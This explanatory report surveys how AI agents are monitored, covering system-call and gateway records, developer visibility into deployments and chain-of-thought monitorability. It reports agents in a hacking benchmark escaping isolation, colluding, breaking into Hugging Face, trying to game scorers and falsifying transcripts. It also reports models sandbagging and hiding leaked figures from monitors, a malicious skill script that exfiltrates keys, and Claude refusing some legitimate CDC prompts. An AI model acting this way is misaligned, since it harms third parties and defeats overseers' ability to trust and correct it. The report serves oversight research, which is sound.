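*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, October 2026) compares the two kinds of record directly. Its tool runs an agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. The tool then applies fixed rules, such as a ban on opening private keys, instead of asking a language model to judge the record. Bühler and colleagues argue that a language model can give different answers to the same evidence, and that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead it. Such text could also mislead AgentSight's analyst, since the trace it reads can include text an attacker wrote.

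They illustrate the gap with an agent that checks a bibliography. The agent uses a *skill*, a folder of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work, and someone has added a script called `sync_cache.sh` to it. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server and then runs the normal check. The agent's log shows one command, which finished without an error. The system records show the program `curl` opening the key file and then connecting to `drop.example.net`.

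Even without an attack, one entry in an agent's log can represent a lot of activity. In a real run of the same task, one logged piece of code made 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications, to look up seven titles.

#### How much they catch

Bühler and colleagues tested the security rules on five kinds of attack, each hidden in a script that came with a skill. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for a total of 50 runs. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and the rules detected 14 of those 18. The rules raised no alarm in the other 32 runs.

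All four misses involved the same attack, a script that added a malicious address to the settings of Git, a program for sharing code. The change was inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work, and nothing left the machine. The change would do harm only if the agent later sent code to that address. A special rule could catch it, but adding an address is normal in many projects.

Unlike AgentSight's case studies, these results give actual rates, but they come from one agent program, one model and five tasks. Even if the 32 runs without a false alarm were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

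In a separate experiment on ordinary work, three models attempted 77 tasks three times each. Bühler and colleagues looked at the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the task's tests. In 16 of them, the agent did something unrelated to the task in at least one run. In six, all with the same model, it read the files used for grading.

The 18% figure comes from a comparison with test results, which show only whether the final answer is correct, and not with the agents' own logs. Some of the behaviour was in the agent's log too, including web searches that nobody had asked for in the bibliography task. The security experiment comes closer to measuring what system records add to an agent's log, because each attack was inside a script that the log would record as one command. But Bühler and colleagues didn't run a monitor on those logs to see how many attacks it would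 catch, so the amount added is still unmeasured.

AgentSpy's timing tests also cast doubt on AgentSight's overhead figures. AgentSpy ran each of 12 tasks ten times with its recording tools and ten times without, and found no significant slowdown. But an agent's running time varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation between 7% and 85% of the median. AgentSight's largest overhead percentage, 4.9%, is 1.1 seconds on a 22.5-second task. If Claude Code's running time varies as much as that of the agents AgentSpy tested, three runs are too few to distinguish that difference from chance. Both tools probably add little overhead, but nobody has measured it precisely.

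AgentSpy's recorder is inside the same virtual machine as the agent, and its results leave that machine only after the run ends. An agent that gained administrator rights there could alter the results before they leave. The design is therefore better suited to testing a skill before use than to monitoring an agent that may be trying to avoid detection.

### A gateway on another machine

A network gateway, which passes traffic between the host and the internet, can run on separate hardware that the agent has no permission to change. It logs destinations, timing and volume, but it can read encrypted content only if it holds the keys. Usually, the agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which decrypts the data, inspects it and sends it on to the destination over its own encrypted connection. This works only if someone has set up the host to accept the gateway's certificate.

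For the malicious script above, the records would differ roughly as follows:

| Where the record comes from | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| The agent program | One command, `sync_cache.sh`, which finished without an error |
| The host's operating system | `curl` opening a private key and connecting to `drop.example.net` |
| A gateway without the keys | An encrypted connection to `drop.example.net`, with its time and size |
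| A gateway with the keys | The private login key as it leaves the company |

The unfamiliar destination might be enough to raise an alarm, even without the content. An ordinary destination is less informative. Bühler and colleagues describe a case, disclosed by OpenAI in September 2026, in which an agent had already found the right data but uploaded them to a public text-sharing site without permission because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. A gateway without the decryption keys could log the visit and the amount of data sent, but it couldn't identify the data. The size and timing of encrypted traffic can reveal more, as a later section explains.

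A gateway also misses more when more of the work stays on the host. In AgentSpy's tests with one of the models, GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent contacted only the model provider in 46 of the 77 tasks. For those tasks, a gateway would have recorded only encrypted traffic with the provider. It would also have missed the Git attack, because that attack made no network connection.

### The Hugging Face break-in from both sides

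In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym and had meant to keep them off the internet. Both companies and a group of outside investigators later published accounts, so we can compare what each could learn from its own records.

#### What the target could see

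Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged an intrusion by connecting several of them. From a log of more than 17,000 events, the company reconstructed the order of the attack, listed the affected credentials and separated real damage from decoys. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model was involved or whose it was. OpenAI identified the models as its own five days after the disclosure, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

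Hugging Face followed this with a technical timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of that detail came from some of the agents' own logs, which the company recovered from an outside machine the agents were using while it was stopping the attack. It matched these against its own platform logs. A target that recovered no such logs would have a much less detailed account.

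The company inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. This was reasonable, since the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets whose names suggested a connection to such tests.

The investigation also revealed a practical problem for monitors like AgentSight that pass their evidence to a language model. When Hugging Face tried leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

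#### What only the agents' side revealed

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) used evidence that no target could collect. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

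Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent" in the singular. Many agents had concluded that their task was impossible, and they seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident instead describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary of the findings, reports that learning about the scorer was the most common motive in the agents' reasoning, but that some agents wanted particular solutions.

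Even this collection lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and it was so large that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

#### Having the records was not enough

OpenAI had access to the agents' side throughout, but for weeks it didn't recognise what was happening. On 27 June, a security tool reported a scan of OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an internal software server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an alert on 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of that server. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

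Another alert on 19 July, about unusual requests involving the server's access rights, contained no reference to Hugging Face either. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation. The two companies connected the incidents by comparing this evidence.

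OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans so openly, but it is the company's own judgement, made after it knew the outcome.

The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts. Greenblatt reports false tool outputs in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the collection. In one, the agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL" and then waits, but the result comes back immediately and reads "SPOOFTEST". The falsifications the investigators found were small tests like this one and easy to notice. Agents also edited some logs they could reach, but the transcripts didn't come from those logs.

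OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both accounts can be true if the system accurately stored the false outputs it received. A monitor relying on those transcripts would still have received the wrong command.

System-call records like those AgentSight and AgentSpy collect could have contained the real command. But on 9 July, two agents independently gained administrator rights in the virtual machine around their sandbox, so they could have tampered with a collector running inside it. A gateway on separate hardware would have been harder to tamper with. However, the agents reached the internet through the software server, which they had permission to use, so a gateway between them and that server would have logged a permitted destination.

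OpenAI is now adding sensors on the hosts, together with network gateways, separate firewalls and alarms for unusual volumes of traffic.

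## What can a developer see of its AI system on a customer's machines?

OpenAI could read its agents' reasoning after the Hugging Face break-in because it was running those agents itself. When a customer runs the AI system, what the developer can see depends on where the model runs and what the developer and customer have agreed about storing data.

Anthropic supplies its Claude models in four ways: from its own servers, from its own servers without keeping the conversations, through other companies' clouds, and as copies on government networks that Anthropic can't reach. Other developers use a fifth way, which is to publish the weights.

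| Arrangement | What reaches the developer | What stays elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's hosted service | Full prompts and replies, stored for a set period | Effects on the customer's machines that the agent program doesn't send back |
| Hosted, with no data retention | The same text while the model is answering; afterwards, only what certain features have to store | The lasting record, if the customer keeps one |
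| Another company's cloud | Usually no conversation text | Prompts and replies, with the cloud company and the customer |
| A copy on an isolated network | Only what the customer chooses to report | Everything else |
| Downloaded open weights | Nothing automatic; perhaps download counts and public reports | Everything else, with users the developer may not know |

### What the terms allow

How long Anthropic keeps data from the hosted service depends on the type of account. The standard 30-day retention period for commercial customers of Claude Code also applied, as of September 2025, to consumers who had not agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. For consumers who had agreed, Anthropic kept the data for five years.

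Anthropic's *Zero data retention* describes an arrangement for qualifying companies in which Anthropic stores neither the prompts nor the replies when their developers use Claude Code in a terminal. The text still passes through Anthropic's servers, so an automatic check could examine a request as it arrives, but nobody at Anthropic could go back and read the conversation a week later.

Zero retention has exceptions. Files that a customer uploads through a separate file service stay until the customer deletes them, and Anthropic may hold cached data for up to 24 hours when a customer asks for replies in a fixed, machine-readable format. Some models also require retention. A customer that wants to use one of these models has to turn on retention for a particular workspace, but the customer's other workspaces stay at zero retention. There could then be a stored record of only one team's work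 at a company where two teams use the system.

When a customer buys the model through a cloud company, that company may hold the record instead of the developer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider processes the customer's data. Even for models that require retention, the stored data remain with Amazon or Google. But Amazon's customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself, under the same controls as on its own service. Knowing that a company gets Claude "through Amazon" is therefore not enough to tell who could investigate an incident.

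Users can also send evidence voluntarily. After someone rates a Claude Code session, the program may offer to upload the transcript and the raw session log. Anthropic keeps these for up to six months. The program removes recognisable passwords for other services but uploads source code unchanged. Organisations with zero data retention never get the offer, though their staff can still describe a problem to Anthropic by email.

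### Studying usage with Clio

A developer that stores millions of conversations still can't have people read them all, and most users wouldn't want it to. Anthropic's answer is Clio, a tool that Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024. It uses language models to read the conversations and gives human analysts a description of the patterns. Suppose one of those conversations is the engineer's request for an architecture diagram. Clio would handle it roughly like this:

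1. **Summarise.** A model extracts a few attributes from the conversation, such as its language and the user's request. The summary might read "add a diagram to a software project's documentation". The model has instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. **Cluster.** Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers, chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups the ones that are close together. The engineer's request might join several thousand others about software documentation.
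3. **Describe.** Another model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Clio drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, since a description of a very small group might identify someone in it.
4. **Check and arrange.** A model looks for identifying details that got through the earlier steps. Clio then sorts the remaining groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse.

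Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million conversations from Claude's consumer service. The largest category was building web and mobile applications, at just over 10% of conversations. They also tested Clio on synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. That is good evidence that the clustering works, although conversations written by a model are probably tidier than real ones.

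Clio can also reveal misuse that is invisible in any one conversation. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. For this kind of safety work, Anthropic also runs Clio on some business traffic and restricts the results to authorised staff. It excludes certain customers, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

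The privacy steps can hide misuse by small groups. If Clio dropped every group with fewer than 50 users (an invented threshold), a ring of 20 people doing something new and dangerous might be missing from the results or end up inside a larger, harmless group. Rao and colleagues quote Tamkin and colleagues' term for this problem, a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", and repeat their warning that patterns found in Claude's usage may not hold for other AI systems with different users.

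#### Why a conversation is not enough

Even an analyst with the full text sees only what the user typed and what the model returned. An administrator who maintains a range of machines and an attacker who plans to break into them might both ask for a script that lists the machines' open ports. If they word their requests alike, Clio will put them in the same group, and an analyst who reads both conversations in full may not be able to tell them apart either. Users can also lie about their reasons, or split a job across several accounts or several companies' models so that no single account or developer receives all of it.

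Later effects are just as hard to learn about. A conversation may end when the model delivers the script, and the developer's records will show whether anyone ran it, and what it did, only if the user comes back and mentions it. The developer can see more with coding agents, because the output of each command goes back to the model, but only until the session ends. If the engineer's colleagues reject the new diagram the next morning, the developer's record still shows a successful task.

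### When privacy controls slow a diagnosis

In September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes three faults that had been making Claude's answers worse since August. All three were in serving infrastructure that Anthropic ran itself.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of that model's requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

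The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfigured group of servers. It occasionally made the model pick words that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. A third fault, introduced at about the same time, came from an error in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for one type of chip. It sometimes made the model exclude the most probable next word from its options.

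Users complained about bad answers, but Anthropic's engineers had trouble finding the causes. The company's internal controls limit how and when engineers can look at conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. So although Anthropic had the data, the engineers couldn't freely examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

Privacy controls were only one reason the faults were hard to find. The faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's routine tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In its account, Anthropic does not estimate how many days the privacy controls added. It promised, among other remedies, to run tests continuously on the live service and to build better tools for investigating users' feedback without weakening privacy.

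Test queries suit this kind of fault because they contain nobody's private data, but they have to reach a faulty server. When a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, 100 test queries have about a 55% chance of hitting the fault at least once, and 500 have about a 98% chance. The tester also has to recognise that the answer is worse than it should be.

### A model on the Pentagon's networks

The isolated case is the hardest to study, because the customers are secretive. A lawsuit has made one of them unusually well documented.

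US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) used versions called Claude Gov, which it got through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

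Much of the early argument was about what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in the department's risk memorandum that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In April, Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into its technology after deployment, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Anthropic also stated in the 96-page filing that it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

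#### What the first court found

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) describes a deployment in which Anthropic has no further role after supplying the model to the department or one of its main contractors. Anthropic can't read the department's prompts, and it can't access, alter or shut down the model. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and it can't be patched like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which the customer then installs in place of the old one.

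Claude Gov contains a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score and records it, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. The ban on the two prohibited uses was therefore purely contractual. If an official had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had no technical way to stop it and no direct way to find out.

Judge Rita Lin concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to its deployed technology. The point was undisputed in the lawsuit because Anthropic submitted evidence that the government didn't rebut, and the government had by then backed away from the claim that Anthropic had such access. This is weaker evidence than a technical inspection would provide. Still, the government and its contractors run the networks in question and had strong reason to produce evidence of a backdoor if they knew of one.

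A developer with no technical view of its system can still hear from people about how it is used. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive asked one of the department's software vendors about the use of Claude. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might interfere. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the record didn't show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job, and that Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company didn't object to the use of Claude in the operation.

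#### How the argument moved to training

With the backdoor claim gone, the government relied on what Anthropic does before delivery. At the July hearing, which Parloff (2026) followed live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, contrasted an AI model with a rifle, which the army can take apart to check that it meets the specification. A model is too large and opaque for that, he argued, so every new version gives the developer another opportunity to add an undisclosed restriction. The department would have to trust Anthropic not to do this, and it no longer trusted the company.

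Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that every leading AI company's models are opaque in the same way. He also argued that the government changed its reasons only after Anthropic showed that it had no control over its models after deployment, and that this suggested the reasons were a pretext.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit that definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. On hidden restrictions, she pointed out that the department and its cloud providers test each Claude model before approving it, and that the government hadn't explained in its record why those tests would be inadequate.

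A month later, the government won the parallel case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit. Two of three judges upheld the designation under the other law, which is worded more broadly. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive.

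In one known case from 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with its partners to fix it. The government saw the episode as an example of how a restriction could block legitimate work at a dangerous moment. Anthropic could point out that the agency wasn't using Claude Gov and had no complaint about the solution.

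According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority also responded to the lack of a kill switch, saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important military operations fail.

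Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and would have limited it to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that openly enforces a contract term the government dislikes.

The two rulings don't conflict over visibility. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that in the appeals case, too, the government abandoned its claim about manipulation after deployment, and that the court relied on training and possible updates instead. A developer can therefore influence how a model will behave on an isolated network without being able to observe what it does there. The customer can log every prompt and reply but can't work out the developer's training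 decisions from the weights.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because of how the court has treated similar rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

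### What travels back along the supply chain

Classified networks are an extreme case, but developers also may not know how their models are used in ordinary business. Rao and colleagues, who collected practitioners' complaints for NIST, cite a finding by Bommasani and colleagues that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from its own customer, and then tells the developer.

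Each company between the developer and the user is another place where a fault report can stop. Suppose a developer licenses a model to a cloud company, which sells it to a software firm, which builds a tool for hospitals. A nurse notices a recurring fault in the tool's summaries. The developer will hear about it only if the hospital tells the software firm, the firm tells the cloud company, and the cloud company tells the developer. If each passed on half of the faults it knew about (an invented figure), the developer would hear about one in eight of the faults the hospital knew about.

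The law or a contract sometimes prevents a company from sharing activity logs. Pratt and Tanjaya point out that the logs may contain personal data that the company can't legally share without consent, and that its privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names doesn't necessarily solve the privacy problem. Chan and colleagues warned that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider work out who its user was. In other cases, the operator doesn't have the information. One workshop participant complained of not knowing which AI systems staff were using on their personal devices.

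Another participant asked how to monitor AI in an "air-gapped" environment, meaning a network with no outside connection. A monitor can run on a separate machine inside such a network, and the tools from the previous section would work there. But the monitor's findings belong to the customer, as Claude Gov's risk scores do. The developer learns nothing unless someone reviews the records, removes anything secret and carries the rest out of the network.

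#### Open weights

A developer that releases open weights often doesn't know whom to ask about their use, as it would with an isolated customer. A site that hosts the weights can count downloads, but one download may serve thousands of people or sit unused on a disk. Users can also copy a model, modify it and publish the result under another name. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse the July break-in, and the model's developer would have received none of those prompts unless Hugging Face chose to share them.

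Licences rarely provide the missing information. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require users to report anything. Meta's licences for its Llama models required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, so almost no one but a few very large companies would have to contact Meta. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it can't tell how many people have switched to the new version.

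### When the law requires the data

A law can require an operator to keep records and report problems even when its contract with the developer does not. The European Union's AI Act does this for *high-risk* systems, which include AI for screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The Act calls those who put a system on the market "providers" and those who use it "deployers".

| Article | Who has to act | What data | How fast |
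|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, when designing the system | Automatic logs of events that help to identify risks and major changes and to monitor the system in use | Throughout the system's life |
| 19 | The provider | The logs under its control | Kept for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer | The logs under its control; warnings about risks; serious incidents | Logs kept for at least six months; risks reported without undue delay, serious incidents immediately |
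| 72 | The provider | Performance data from deployers and other sources | Throughout the system's life, under a written plan |

Suppose a bank finds that the AI system it uses to assess loan applications has begun to reject nearly everyone from one district. If the bank has reason to think this puts people's rights at risk, Article 26 requires it to inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. If the fault amounts to a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

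Under these articles, a provider is more likely to receive warnings than raw data. A deployer has to keep its logs, but Article 26 doesn't require it to send them to the provider, and Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. A provider that wants regular access to the data still has to negotiate for it.

The provider may not be the model's developer. If a software firm builds the loan system on Claude and sells it under its own name, the firm is the provider and receives the bank's warning. Anthropic would hear of it only if the firm passed it on. Most coding agents, including the one in the running example, fall outside the high-risk category. Systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes also fall outside it, so none of these duties would apply to a European equivalent of the Pentagon's deployment.

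The duties also do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In May, the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. In practice, this also delays Article 72, because that article covers only systems that the law classes as high-risk.

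#### Automated vehicles

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The car has to record, with the date and time, when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. This record makes it possible to establish later whether the person or the system was driving.

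The regulation requires the manufacturer, not the car's owner, to have a process for monitoring incidents that the system causes and to report critical ones, such as collisions with other road users, to the authority that approved the vehicle. It sets no specific deadline, but the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give manufacturers one month to report a safety problem that they need to fix. The EU rules also require a yearly report on how the vehicles are performing. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general that includes requirements for monitoring and reporting while vehicles are in service.

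The recorder is in the car, however, and Regulation No. 157 doesn't require the car to transmit its data. After a crash, an investigator may have to connect a reader to the wrecked car. Near misses leave no wreck to examine and often lead to no complaint, so a manufacturer that wants to learn about them has to build its own data link and get whatever permission the owner and the privacy laws require.

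## How much does a monitor lose when it cannot see the model's reasoning or internal state?

The logs that laws and contracts require mostly record what an AI system did. To learn why, a monitor needs evidence from inside the model, and most of that evidence never leaves the machines that run the model.

| Level | What a monitor would read | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Final outputs | The message to the user, such as "I added a diagram" | Anyone who uses the model |
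| Actions | Tool calls and their results | The operator, and usually whoever runs the model |
| Chain of thought | The text the model writes as its reasoning before it answers or acts | Whoever runs the model; customers often get a summary or nothing |
| Activations | The numbers the network computes while it processes each token | Whoever runs the model, usually only for a moment |
| Weights and training data | The finished network and the material that shaped it | The developer; for open-weight models, anyone can get the weights |

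A monitor with *black-box access* can only send inputs and read outputs. *White-box access* includes the weights and activations. The chain of thought is ordinary text and would be easy to send to another machine, but developers often withhold it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed developers' services in May, OpenAI gave customers only summaries of the reasoning and a count of its tokens. Anthropic's service could return the full text, a summary or nothing, and its Fable and Mythos models returned nothing by default.

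Davies and Bearman (2026) give two reasons for this caution in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Competitors could train their own models on the reasoning, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer.

An outside monitor may not receive even summaries of the model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. Another tester, Apollo Research, could read Astra's full chain of thought for two days. Apollo had never had that access to Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with an older model instead.

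### What the chain of thought adds

If an agent deletes a customer database, the command alone is enough to raise an alarm. But suppose a researcher asks an agent to write a safety test and gets a poor one. The agent may have done its best, or it may have underperformed on purpose (*sandbagging*). The actions could look the same in both cases, but the chain of thought might contain a plan to leave a bug in the test.

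In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests for measuring this difference, and OpenAI used it again for Astra. In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The questions are of three kinds:

- **Influence:** the testers add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether it changed the answer.
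- **Process:** the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, such as which theorem it used in a proof.
- **Outcome:** the monitor has to tell whether the work has a certain property, such as code that cheats its way past the tests.

The testers let the monitor read only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. They score it with g-mean², the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

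Monitors that could read the chain of thought, with or without the actions, did substantially better than monitors that had only actions and outputs. Their scores also generally rose as the chain of thought got longer. But the size of the gap depends on the tests, and questions about influence favour a monitor that can read reasoning. For highly destructive behaviour, OpenAI thinks the actions alone would usually be incriminating enough.

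In tests of smaller models, monitors limited to actions again scored much lower. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) covers two open models called Ouro, which run the same layers several times before writing each token and so can do more computation without writing it out. On a legal-judgement task, the action-only monitor's score on the smaller model fell from 93% to 32% as the number of loops rose from four to eight, although its score on the larger model rose slightly.

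#### A shrinking advantage

Astra's chain of thought is less useful to a monitor than Sol's. It is often shorter, sometimes empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence. For example, when Astra got around a restriction in a coding task, it tended to describe the workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly described bypassing the rule. Most, but not all, of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length.

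Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but partly because Astra hid its misbehavior less well, which is not reassuring. In one test, both models were secretly assigned to leak confidential figures while writing up a conference. Sol hid the figures in acrostics and image data. Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text, which the monitor found more easily. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, Astra sometimes escaped monitors that read only its reasoning and rarely escaped those that also read its actions, except when the task was to sandbag.

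One reason for the decline is that Astra can do more without writing its reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute tested the difficulty of competition maths problems that each model could solve half the time with no chain of thought. The limit was problems of about 31 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, but the institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

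OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to greater capability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Astra is hard to monitor* that the drop is too large for capability alone to explain. He points to Astra's use of recurrent depth, a form of looping like Ouro's, though he accepts that OpenAI uses only a little of it. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without details of the model's design. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outside evaluators those details and the full chain of thought.

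### Does the written reasoning show what drives the model?

Reading the chain of thought helps a monitor only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways it may not. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words mean little. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

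Researchers can test for these problems by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, or by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer gets worse. To look for hidden information, they can reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, its performance depended partly on the exact wording.

We can expect long reasoning to be visible because an ordinary language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this *necessity* from a model's *propensity* to write out its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the known failures of monitoring came from tasks the model could have done without a chain of thought, and that monitoring works when the model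 needs one. Baker and colleagues found that monitors reliably caught leading models cheating on coding tasks.

#### An influence the model never mentions

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested the necessity argument on difficult medical diagnoses. They kept only cases that the model got right less than 1% of the time without a chain of thought. They then ran each case many times with a piece of information about the patient, such as sex, and many times without it.

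Suppose (with invented numbers) that the model gets the diagnosis right in 50 of 100 runs when the record includes the patient's sex, and in 40 of 100 when it doesn't. The sex must then have influenced at least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20%. In general, if *p*₁ is the success rate with the information and *p*₀ the rate without it, the minimum share is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the models' reasoning almost never mentioned either. A chain of thought that a monitor could rely on would mention the patient's sex at least as often as it influenced the answers. The method can't identify which individual answers were affected.

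The models were much smaller than Astra, and nobody had asked them to hide anything, but OpenAI found a similar pattern in Astra. When testers added a patient's opinion to a health question, Astra's answers shifted, while its reasoning justified them in a way that appeared independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so in this case a monitor could learn something from the output that was missing from the reasoning.

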